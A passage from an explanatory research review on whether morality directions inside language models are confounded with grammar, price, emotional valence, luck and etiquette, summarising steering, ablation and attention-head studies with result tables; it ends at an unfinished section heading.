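The price ratings went more badly wrong. Qwen2.5 7B seemed to rate an object, such as a watch, as less valuable when it appeared near a crime. When the model rated the objects alone, its price ratings correlated at 0.78 with their actual prices. Within the stories, that correlation fell to 0.24 in the first version of the study and 0.30 in the revised one, while the price ratings correlated at 0.73 with the model's own moral ratings.

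The prompt may have contributed to this. It asked for an object's value on the same −10 to +10 scale used for morality, and a model could take the negative end to mean "bad". Asking for an amount in dollars would have been a cleaner test. There are also no human ratings to show whether the stories would have affected people's estimates.

### Which models, and in which direction?

The revised version of the study covers many more models, and the table gives a selection. It shows how well each of the three kinds of rating followed the property it was supposed to measure. It also shows how far the grammar and price ratings followed morality instead.

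| Model | Moral ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with retail price | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
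| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The effect is weak or absent in the large closed models, but neither size nor openness alone explains the pattern. GPT-OSS 20B is fairly small and has public weights, yet its ratings separate the three kinds of value almost as well as those of Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3 235B is more than ten times larger than GPT-OSS 20B, but its price ratings follow morality about as closely as they follow price.

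The models' moral ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with the human moral ratings. Their correlation with the human grammar ratings was about 0.05, the same as that between the human moral and grammar ratings. They also did not follow the price of the object. Morality influences the models' ratings of grammar and price, but there is little sign that grammar or price influences their moral ratings.

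This asymmetry is only limited reassurance that other qualities don't contaminate the moral judgment in morality directions, because grammar and price are easy confounds to resist. A misspelled sentence about a kidney donation is about as heartwarming as a correct one, so the 68 sentences never separate moral goodness from pleasantness. The actions are also extreme, ranging from rescuing a child from a fire to attacking a crowd. A model that only sorted them into good, neutral and bad would already correlate very highly with human ratings.

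For the same reason, unpleasantness rather than wrongness may be affecting the grammar ratings. A well-written sentence about a landslide would help test this. If a model also rated its grammar lower, immorality could not be the cause, since nobody in the sentence did anything wrong.

Another possible explanation is surprise. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. If sentences about atrocities are more unexpected than sentences about kindness, a model could rate them as less grammatical for that reason. Cho and colleagues control for perplexity, but the partial correlation they print looks like a misprint, so it can't settle the question. The price ratings are better evidence against this explanation, since there is no obvious reason why an unexpected sentence would make a watch seem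 cheap.

### The same sentences inside the models

Cho and colleagues also computed a vector for each kind of value, using a difference of means over 48 pairs of separate examples. The grammar pairs contrast sentences such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store". The price pairs contrast objects such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

The moral pairs contrast heroism with mass murder. For example, one narrator smuggles clean water into a war zone on foot, while another sets off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. Many of the heroic examples also contain danger and violence, so the two sides probably differ less in pleasantness than the verbs behind MoralDirection did. But Cho and colleagues did not match the two sides for valence. The sides also differ in subject. Several of the crimes involve advanced technology such as engineered viruses and deepfakes, while the good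 deeds mostly help a few people at personal risk. So the vector may contain valence and other confounds as well as morality.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the test sentences' scores on the moral and grammar vectors peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. The asymmetry appeared there too, with moral differences strongly affecting the grammar scores but differences in grammar having no significant effect on the moral scores.

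At layer 11 of the same model, however, the study's analysis of variance attributed about five times as much of the variation in the moral vector's scores to grammar as to morality. In the last layer, grammar again had a significant effect, but it was only about 7 percent as large as morality's. A model can thus give faithful moral ratings even when a vector labelled "moral" at the wrong layer mostly tracks something else.

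The results for price do not fit a single axis of goodness with "expensive" and "morally good" toward the same end. In early layers, the moral and price scores correlated positively, at 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral Small 24B. In the middle layers, the correlations turned negative, reaching −0.80, −0.47 and −0.56 respectively, and sentences about good deeds scored as if their objects were cheaper.

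Cho and colleagues describe the reversal but don't explain it. The price vector may be part of the reason. Its expensive examples include superyachts and private islands, and its cheap ones include a paper airplane and a rocking horse, so it could track luxury or playfulness along with price. In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer chosen for the price test, the vector hardly tracked price in the stories, since the object's price level had no clear effect on the price scores and the story's morality had a very large one.

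### Removing the moral vector

These correlations leave open whether the moral vector causes the distorted ratings. Cho and colleagues therefore changed the activations at every token, one layer at a time, while the models rated sentences. With *d* for the moral vector, scaled to length one, and *x* for an activation, the edit is

*x*′ = *x* − α(*d*·*x*)*d*.

When α = 1, this is ordinary ablation, which sets the activation's score on *d* to zero. When α = 2, the score's sign flips, so +3 becomes −3. They call this double ablation and preferred it because its effects were more consistent and more selective.

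As a check, Cho and colleagues used 464 moral scenarios that people had rated in earlier studies. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the vector lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones from 0.92 to 0.68, so the model does use the vector for moral judgments. In the same layers, the grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones, and the correlation between the price ratings and retail prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. That closes about 60 percent of the gap between the distorted ratings and the 0.78 the model achieved on objects alone, although picking the best of many layers inflates this figure. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues counted a change as significant only if it was also larger than the change in a control task, rating the size of animals.

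Double ablation probably improves the price ratings because the moral vector at one layer carries only part of the moral influence, and reversing it cancels some of what reaches the ratings by other routes. If the vector carried all of the influence, reversing it would not help. Suppose a price rating equals the true price plus some amount times moral goodness, and price and goodness are independent, as they are in these sentences. Reversing the vector would turn the plus into a minus, so the rating would be equally distorted in the opposite direction and its correlation with price would stay the same.

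Ablating the grammar vector made the grammar ratings worse, as expected, but in some layers it also brought the moral ratings closer to the human ones. This is a small sign that the grammar vector interferes with the moral ratings too. Ablating the price vector had no consistent effect on the price ratings, probably because they were already poor.

The experiment shows that something in the moral vector distorts judgments of grammar and price, but not that its moral content is responsible, because Cho and colleagues did not repeat the test with a vector for valence alone. If removing that vector corrected the ratings just as well, the distortion would come from valence.

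### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, could create the mixture because it often rewards answers people prefer without specifying why they are better. To test this, Cho and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text. Base models are bad at giving ratings, so the comparison uses only scores on the vectors.

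The base versions also had significant correlations between moral and grammar scores and between moral and price scores, so the mixing begins before instruction tuning. The effect of instruction tuning varies by model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions did not differ significantly in the middle layers where ablation had worked. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlations differed by 0.15 for grammar and 0.58 for price. In Mistral Small 24B, they differed by 1.07 and 1.31. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference greater than 1 means that the correlation changed sign between versions. In that model, instruction tuning seems to have reorganised how the kinds of value relate to each other.

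### Moral goodness and good fortune

Embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector without writing a reply, show that a vector's label can be misleading. Cho and colleagues built a grammar vector in one of OpenAI's embedding models by subtracting phrases such as "poorly written" from phrases such as "well written". Its scores for the 68 sentences correlated at only 0.14 with human ratings of grammar but at 0.68 with human ratings of morality, so it was mainly a moral or evaluative vector. The corresponding moral vector correlated at 0.82 with morality and −0.01 with grammar. Google's embedding model was an exception to the one-way pattern, because its moral vector correlated at 0.53 with morality and 0.33 with grammar.

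An earlier study, *Value as Semantic Embedding* by Leshinskaya and Alek Chakroff (2023), tested a confound much more relevant to morality directions. It examined GPT-3.5 embeddings for moral value and hedonic value, meaning how good something is for the person it happens to. Both were separable from an unrelated property, but they were "deeply entangled" with each other. For example, "winning the lottery" received a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" a low one.

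In these examples, good and bad luck affect the moral score. Winning the lottery is a pleasure and losing a wallet is a misfortune, but neither is a good or bad deed. The examples come from an older model, so they don't show how common or how large such errors are in current ones. They do show why the faithful moral ratings in the later study are only limited reassurance. Correcting a sentence's grammar or swapping a Casio for a Patek Philippe barely changes how fortunate anyone in the story is, so a moral vector could pass both tests and still count a lottery win as a good deed.

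## Does the emotional colouring of a text change a model's moral judgment?

If a direction scores a lottery win like a good deed, its scores should also shift with feelings that have no bearing on the act. On the 0.8/0.6 blend, a theft described in a neutral tone scores −0.8. If the thief is miserable about the weather and the text's valence drops to −1, the score falls to −1.4, although the theft is no worse. The same drop in valence also lowers a kind act's score by 0.6. If a model based its verdicts on such a direction, irrelevant gloom should lower its rating of every act by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

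### Giving the narrator a feeling

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested seven models on first-person accounts of everyday conduct. They took 4,678 situations that people disagree about from Social Chemistry 101, all originally from the Reddit forum where strangers vote on who behaved badly. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one of six positive emotions and one of six negative emotions, and inserted each into its own version of the text with a fixed template. For example, a narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. The seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

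They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, from the justice section of ETHICS. These come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, that differ by a few words. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is reasonable on an anniversary, but not after cheating on him. They added the same emotions to all four claims in a group. A reversal means that the average ratings of the two kinds of claim changed order.

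| Model | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive emotion | Groups reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
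| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

For the Reddit situations, positive emotions raised the ratings in six models, and negative emotions lowered them in five. The ratings from the most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed by a quarter of a point at most. The changes were about as large for acts that most people judge the same way, so they don't come only from borderline cases.

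The reversals are the most alarming result, but they are hard to attribute to valence. An emotion that moved all four ratings in a group by the same amount would leave their order unchanged, so a reversal means either that the emotion affected reasonable and unreasonable claims differently or that the ratings varied by chance. Saim and Jiang don't report how often the order changes when a model rates the unmodified claims twice. Their formula also counts a tie as a reversal, and because it compares the new order with the model's original one, some reversals may correct a mistake.

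Contrary to expectation, remorse tended to raise acceptability and relief tended to lower it. When these two are excluded, positive emotions raised acceptability on average in all seven models, though only barely in Gemini 3 Flash, and negative emotions lowered it on average in all seven. The exceptions make moral sense, because remorse suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong, while relief may suggest that the narrator expected to be caught.

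But if remorse bears on the moral verdict, other emotions may too. One of the four templates reads "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. Cutting a daughter off from the internet out of anger is arguably worse than doing so out of compassion, so a lower rating may be correct. The rating prompt also encouraged differences, because it showed the three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the act's acceptability. There was no control with a neutral insertion such as "Feeling sleepy", so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from valence alone.

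Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four followed the models' usual pattern, and another rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals. All four, like the models, were more lenient toward remorse. Four raters are too few to generalize from, but the averages suggest that people's moral verdicts don't simply follow the valence of the emotion. The changes in the human ratings were also small, much closer to those of GPT-5.1 than to those of Qwen3 8B.

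### Stories that have nothing to do with the act

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the emotional content separate from the act being judged. They put a short story before each moral question and linked the two with the word "Later". They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a database with readers' ratings of pleasantness. In one, you eat a quiet Saturday breakfast. In another, you brush out an elaborate hairdo, and in a third, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve at a train station. The researchers removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from ordinary duties.

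In one test, four models read 687 scenarios and chose between two actions, one clearly better than the other, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In another, they judged whether each of 500 everyday acts was good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives average probabilities.

| Model | Better action, no story | Better action, neutral story | Better action, unpleasant story | "It's wrong", neutral story | "It's wrong", unpleasant story |
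|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 35.5% | 32.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of more than 30 percent, comes from Llama 3.2 3B. A neutral story alone lowered that model's probability of choosing the better action by about 20 points, so only the further drop of 9 points with unpleasant stories can be due to unpleasantness. Qwen3 4B shows a clearer effect of emotion, because neutral stories left its choices almost unchanged and unpleasant ones lowered the probability by 12.7 points. Unpleasant images had much weaker effects, of at most 1.6 points compared with neutral images.

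If a morality direction contains valence, a model judging a single act should condemn it more after an unpleasant story, and three of the four models did. When a model chooses between two actions, the same story precedes both and should lower both scores equally, so valence in the direction should not make the model prefer the worse action.

A better explanation for the choices is that the models were predicting what someone in a bad mood would do. Shaw and colleagues found signs of this when they let Qwen3 4B reason before answering. After a story about a dirty roommate, the model wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might influence the decision. Reasoning still reduced the difference between neutral and unpleasant stories from 11.3 points to 1.2 on 50 scenarios.

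When the models were told to ignore irrelevant context, the gap between neutral and unpleasant stories shrank from 12.7 to 2.8 points in Qwen3 4B but grew from 2.1 to 3.1 in Gemma 3 4B.

Results on longer cases also don't fully fit the simple prediction that unpleasant text lowers the moral score of whatever follows it. Shaw and colleagues had the models judge 250 full posts from the Reddit forum. In Gemma 3 4B, the probability of blaming the narrator, alone or together with others, rose from 19.7 percent after a neutral story to 25.5 percent after an unpleasant one. In Qwen3 4B, it fell from 25.7 to 18.7 percent, although the prediction implies a rise in both models.

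### When distress gives a reason to act

Negative emotion in a text can also make a model more likely to break a moral rule. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added vivid descriptions of suffering to 138 dilemmas in which breaking a rule would relieve that suffering. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. Most of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule. The typical increase was 5 to 15 percentage points, a range that also covers two other kinds of change to the dilemmas. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the emotional descriptions raised the share who would break the rule by 10.5 percentage points.

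The hostages' suffering is a reason to rescue them, so this case doesn't test whether irrelevant feeling changes the verdict. It does show that a text's valence can't predict the verdict unless we also know what the feeling is about, because an unpleasant description can still support the rescue.

### Feelings without words

Steering can add valence without changing the text. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 4B toward disgust while it rated how harmful the acts in moral vignettes were and how strongly they deserved condemnation. Condemnation rose overall, but the model still condemned more harmful acts more strongly. Of these results, this is the closest to the roughly equal shift we would expect from a blend of goodness and valence. But disgust is more specific than valence, and psychologists dispute how reliably disgust from an unrelated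 source affects people's moral judgments.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* goes further and keeps the feeling out of the text entirely. Its valence vector comes from 448 short first-person passages, half about states such as contentment or relief and half about states such as frustration or dread. The passages describe simmering soup, overflowing inboxes and parking trouble, so they contain little moral content.

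In the strictest experiment, a model first writes 12 short descriptions of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. It then processes the same conversation again, with the valence vector added at its middle layer only during the turns about one zone. A language model stores some of the numbers it computes for each token in a key-value cache and reuses them when it processes later tokens. Steering changes these stored numbers while every word stays the same. Steering is then switched off, and the model must choose which zone to continue in.

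Positive steering made a zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so. In one conversation with OLMo 2 32B, the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. It reversed in all five when the final question asked which zone to avoid, so the steering did more than make one zone's name more likely as a reply.

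The controls included 24 random directions of the same length as the valence vector. Because random directions may not represent anything in a model, there were also vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These three were nearly at right angles to the valence vector, with absolute cosines of at most 0.07, and affected choice less than it did in the five models. These results show that not every meaningful vector changes preferences in this way. But none of the controls is evaluative, so a vector for politeness or moral goodness might have had as large an effect as the valence vector.

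Two further findings suggest that models can represent emotional valence separately from content and learn later to use it in making choices. In five models, adding valence by steering hardly affected how accurately the model could repeat an earlier passage word for word, so the valence had not displaced the content. In the OLMo model, hidden valence barely affected choices at the end of pretraining. This effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The valence vector hardly changed over this training, with a cosine above 0.99 between the first and last versions, so training had apparently connected an existing valence signal to the model's choices.

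### Where do feeling and moral judgment meet?

The experiment with zones doesn't involve moral judgment, and the other experiments fit two explanations. Irrelevant gloomy text may change the model's internal estimate of how good the act is, or the model may estimate goodness correctly and store valence separately, but base its answer on both.

Suppose a theft has a goodness of −1 and gloomy wording lowers the text's valence from 0 to −1. If the wording lowers the model's estimate of goodness to −1.3 and the model answers with that estimate, its verdict is −1.3. If the estimate stays at −1 but the model adds 0.3 times the valence when it answers, its verdict is also −1.3. We cannot distinguish these cases from ratings alone, however many we collect.

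Some evidence suggests that emotional valence and moral content combine late in a model's processing. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* found that training can change how valence affects choice while leaving the valence vector almost intact. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found a shared good-or-bad direction at the last token before the answer, along with information about whether a sentence concerns morality. But the first study didn't ask for moral judgments, and the second didn't add irrelevant emotional content to the text.

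Researchers could adapt the zone experiment to decide between the explanations. They would give the model a neutral story, an unrelated act and then a question about the act, once normally and once with the valence vector added only during the story. Because the words are the same in both runs, they could combine stored numbers from the two before the model reads the question.

| Numbers stored for the story | Numbers stored for the act | What a changed verdict would mean |
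|---|---|---|
| From the steered run | From the normal run | The feeling reaches the answer directly from the story |
| From the normal run | From the steered run | The feeling has altered what the model stores about the act |

A changed verdict in the second row would not show whether steering had changed the model's moral estimate, because the model might store valence alongside that estimate at the words describing the act. Researchers could test this by repeating the steered run while resetting the activations at those words to their normal values along a morality direction computed from crossed cases. In the example, the verdict would then return to −1 if gloom had changed the moral estimate, but stay at −1.3 if goodness and valence were separate.

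An ordinary morality direction would give a misleading result here. If goodness and valence were separate signals and researchers reset the activations along the 0.8/0.6 blend of the two, goodness would end up 0.48 above its normal value and valence 0.64 below. The verdict would be about −0.71, more lenient than it would be without the gloom, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the gloom had affected the verdict by changing the model's moral estimate.

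The experiment would need to ask both whether the act is acceptable and whether it is wrong, so that a tendency to answer "yes" is not mistaken for a change in moral judgment. It would also need a control vector for arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is), because an unpleasant story can differ from a neutral one in arousal as well as valence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found that the arrangement of emotions inside two models matched human ratings of valence and arousal in many layers. Researchers should also repeat the test with real stories of equal length, because strong steering can produce activations that ordinary text rarely does.

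Where to read a morality direction depends on whether irrelevant emotional colouring changes the model's moral estimate or only its answer. If it changes only the answer, a direction read at the description of the act, before the question, could be free of it. If it changes the estimate itself, the same theft will score as worse when the text describes a gloomy day, even along a perfectly recovered moral vector.

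## Do models judge rudeness and wrongdoing with the same machinery?

Rudeness is harder to separate from wrongdoing than negative sentiment is. A gloomy day has no bearing on whether a theft is wrong, but rudeness, like theft, is a fault in what someone does. If a model used one mechanism to find fault with all kinds of conduct, a morality direction would respond to rudeness even if the contrast set contained no rude acts.

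In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini compared moral judgments with judgments of etiquette and three other kinds of norm in 14 open models. The same attention heads contributed to all of these judgments, and a single direction could shift them all. The models also encoded which kind of norm applied, but this made only a small difference to their judgments.

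### Pairs that differ by a word or two

Suppose a model is completing "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and researchers find a component that shifts the answer from "wrong" to "justified". The component could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". Comparing moral prompts with neutral ones can't show which. Only one of the earlier studies of moral components that Liga and colleagues cite, by Yu and colleagues, compared moral content with another kind of norm.

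Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which the better and worse versions differ by one to three tokens. Their categories follow Turiel's distinction between morality and other norms.

| Kind of pair | Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better or worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property, loyalty | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
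| Etiquette | Manners and convention | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Prudential | The agent's own interests | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Aesthetic | How well someone makes or does something | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | Quality of reasoning or evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
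| Descriptive | None, since nobody's conduct is at issue | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

They call the etiquette, prudential, aesthetic and epistemic pairs "normative", for short.

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The study kept the 227 pairs for which at least four raters picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended class of difference (moral, some other norm, or no norm). The raters also scored how moral each difference was, from 0 to 3. Moral pairs averaged 2.8. Pairs involving some other norm averaged 0.2 overall, and the etiquette pairs among them averaged 0.3. Rudeness can wrong someone, but these raters saw hardly any wrong in the etiquette breaches, so the pairs are a fair test of manners separately from morality. The panel was small, however, and none of the raters was a native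 English speaker.

The study tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Every prompt began with two example sentences, "A sunny day at the beach is good" and "A flat tire on the highway is bad". One of the phrases came next, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score is the total probability the model gives to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total for 14 negative ones. The difference in score between the two versions of a phrase measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

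With "morally" in the prompt, the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for normative pairs and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. Without it, the three were almost equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. The models' preference for comforting a child over mocking it was then barely stronger than their preference for a good harvest over a bad one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people use moral language to claim that a norm is very important and applies widely, which may be one reason the word matters so much. A simpler reason is that "morally" fits poorly in a judgment about something like a harvest.

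These experiments all tested text completion. The instruction-tuned models also received raw text, without their usual chat format, so the results may not carry over to how they answer users.

### Measuring a head's share of a verdict

Liga and colleagues measured how much each attention head matters. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and took the resulting change in the score as that head's effect on the pair.

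In an earlier search using 73 other moral pairs, the researchers had picked the ten heads in each model whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive ones. A head that specialises in morality should be among them, but a larger raw effect on moral pairs doesn't show that a head specialises in morality. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs, because effects of all kinds were larger on those pairs.

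They therefore divided each head's effect by the total for the pair. If *e* is the effect of a head, its share is

share = |*e*| / (sum of |*e*| over all heads).

Suppose a model had four heads, with effects of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 on the moral pair (the crying child) and half as much on the etiquette pair (the party host). The first two heads account for 0.30 of the total 0.40 on the moral pair and 0.15 of 0.20 on the etiquette pair, a share of 75 percent in both cases. The ratio of the moral share to the etiquette share is 1, which gives no sign that these heads are specific to moral content, although their raw effects are twice as large on the moral pair. If their share on the etiquette pair had been 50 percent, the ratio would have been 1.5. Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues decided to treat ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as no meaningful difference and ratios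 above 1.5 as a strong preference for moral content.

The table gives the ratios for the ten heads, averaged over the models, with confidence intervals in brackets. The luck pairs, added later, describe people to whom something good or bad happens.

| Comparison of shares | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral to all normative pairs | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Moral to etiquette pairs | 0.95 (0.86–1.05) | 0.94 (0.86–1.04) |
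| Normative to descriptive pairs | 1.19 (1.13–1.26) | 1.21 (1.14–1.28) |
| Normative to luck pairs | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |
| Luck to descriptive pairs | 1.08 (1.01–1.15) | 1.22 (1.11–1.32) |

The attention heads most likely to be specialized for morality contribute the same share to a model's judgment of a guest who avoids the host as to its judgment of someone who mocks a child. The etiquette figures come from only 18 pairs, the ones raters most clearly saw as matters of etiquette, but their intervals still rule out a strong preference for moral cases. Individual models ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 on the main comparison with the cue word and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it.

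To check whether the original search had missed the moral heads, Liga and colleagues chose ten heads afresh using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the cue word, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04. Heads similarly chosen on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by 1.01, so the first result was hardly specific to morality. Without the cue word, the heads chosen on moral pairs had no advantage (0.99), while the ratio for those chosen on normative pairs was 1.12.

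### What the models lose without these heads

Copying a head's output shows that the head can change a verdict, but not whether the verdict normally depends on it. Liga and colleagues tested this by ablation, replacing the output of all ten heads with its average over many prompts. The typical model lost 23 percent of its gap on moral pairs with the cue word and 18 percent without it. On normative pairs, it lost 28 and 21 percent. Ablating ten random heads reduced the gap by about 1 percent. In 10 of the 14 models, the loss on moral pairs was larger than for any of 20 random sets of heads.

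More than three quarters of the moral preference remained, so these heads account for only part of how the model reaches a verdict. Other components could process morality specifically, and Liga and colleagues found small traces of this.

They also removed the heads while the models judged 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half acceptable and half not. One acceptable scenario is "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people." The difference in average score between the two groups shrank by 37 to 39 percent, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. The heads therefore also matter for text the researchers didn't write. But the models still separated the two groups almost as well, with the AUROC falling only from 0.90 to 0.86 when the prompt included "morally". This check can't show whether the heads favour morality over manners, because all the scenarios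 are about morality.

The results are weaker when the answer contains no evaluative word. Liga and colleagues presented the two versions of each pair as options A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads reduced the preference by 24 percent on moral pairs and 21 percent on normative ones, compared with 5 and 7 percent for random heads. But the reduction was larger than for every random set in only six models on moral pairs and seven on normative ones. In the other models, the heads may contribute more to producing words like "good" and "wrong" than to judging the conduct.

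### Winning a raffle

In the older embeddings that Leshinskaya and Chakroff examined, winning the lottery scored as morally good. Liga and colleagues tested something similar with 58 pairs in which a person has good or bad luck and nobody behaves well or badly. One pair contrasts winning the raffle at a village fair with losing it, and another contrasts getting through the winter without a cold with catching one.

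Without the cue word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on the luck pairs as on the normative pairs, and 1.22 times their share on descriptive pairs about things, such as the harvest. So a phrase only has to be about a person to produce the larger share, even if nobody has acted well or badly. With the cue word, the share on the luck pairs was about halfway between the shares on the normative pairs and the pairs about things, so some sensitivity to judged conduct remains. Three language models checked the 58 luck pairs instead of the human raters. On the main pairs, the models had agreed closely with the raters but were more lenient about which ones to keep.

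This is worrying for morality directions, because how well things turn out for someone is very close to valence. But a model can process luck and cruelty with the same heads and still distinguish them. From the ten heads' combined output, a linear classifier could identify which of the five standards a phrase involved 83 percent of the time without the cue word, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The output of ten random heads worked just as well. Shared heads therefore don't settle whether the vectors for morality and manners are the same, and we have to compare the vectors to find out.

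### One direction for every verdict

Liga and colleagues computed a stance direction by subtracting the average activation for unacceptable versions from the average for acceptable ones, at the last token before the verdict. At three quarters of the models' depth, the stance direction from moral pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the one from normative pairs alone. Even a direction from the descriptive pairs, which covered topics such as harvests, was nearly as close, at 0.62 to 0.88.

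Suppose the moral and normative directions each consist of a shared part and a separate part, in the same proportions, and that all three parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine then equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. In that case, 72 to 94 percent of the moral stance direction's squared length would be common to all kinds of norm, and the remaining 6 to 28 percent would combine specifically moral content with sampling noise. The noise could be considerable, since each direction averages only a few dozen pairs. Comparing moral directions computed from two separate sets of moral pairs would show how much of that remainder is noise, but Liga and colleagues don't report this comparison.

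Etiquette makes up only about a fifth of the normative pairs in this comparison, and there is no separate cosine for morality and etiquette. The closest evidence on manners alone is the ratio of 0.95 or 0.94 for the heads, which measures something else.

The steering results agreed with the cosines. One step along the stance direction raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240 percent of the gap between them, and typically by 70 to 150 percent. A single step therefore makes mocking a crying child score about as well as comforting one did before. The effect was similar for rude guests, hacked hedges and failed harvests, in all 14 models, with and without the cue word. The main text says this direction came from the normative pairs alone, but the appendix says the moral pairs were used too. With cosines this high, the two versions would probably have similar effects.

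These directions may be similar partly because they encode the answer the model is about to give, as with the axis that Lu and colleagues computed from opinions. In the smaller Llama models, Liga and colleagues reversed most or all of the gap for every kind of pair by reversing one direction that favours positive over negative answer words. Moral and normative directions might differ more at the words that describe the act, before the model has to give a verdict, but Liga and colleagues computed theirs only at the last token.

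Their category direction runs from the average normative phrase to the average moral one. Adding it in prompts without the word "morally" lowered the evaluation of every kind of phrase, and the drop was not consistently larger for moral phrases.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose comforting the child has a valence of +2 and mocking it −4, while greeting the host has +1 and avoiding the host −1. The moral phrases then average −1 and the etiquette phrases 0. Subtracting the etiquette average from the moral average leaves a valence of −1 in the category direction, even though each set has one good act and one bad act. Liga and colleagues likewise conclude that adding the direction mostly conveys the negative tone that moral content has in their pairs. To remove valence, the two sets therefore need acts that are about equally pleasant or unpleasant, as well as the same balance of good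 and bad acts.

### Rude acts and rude words

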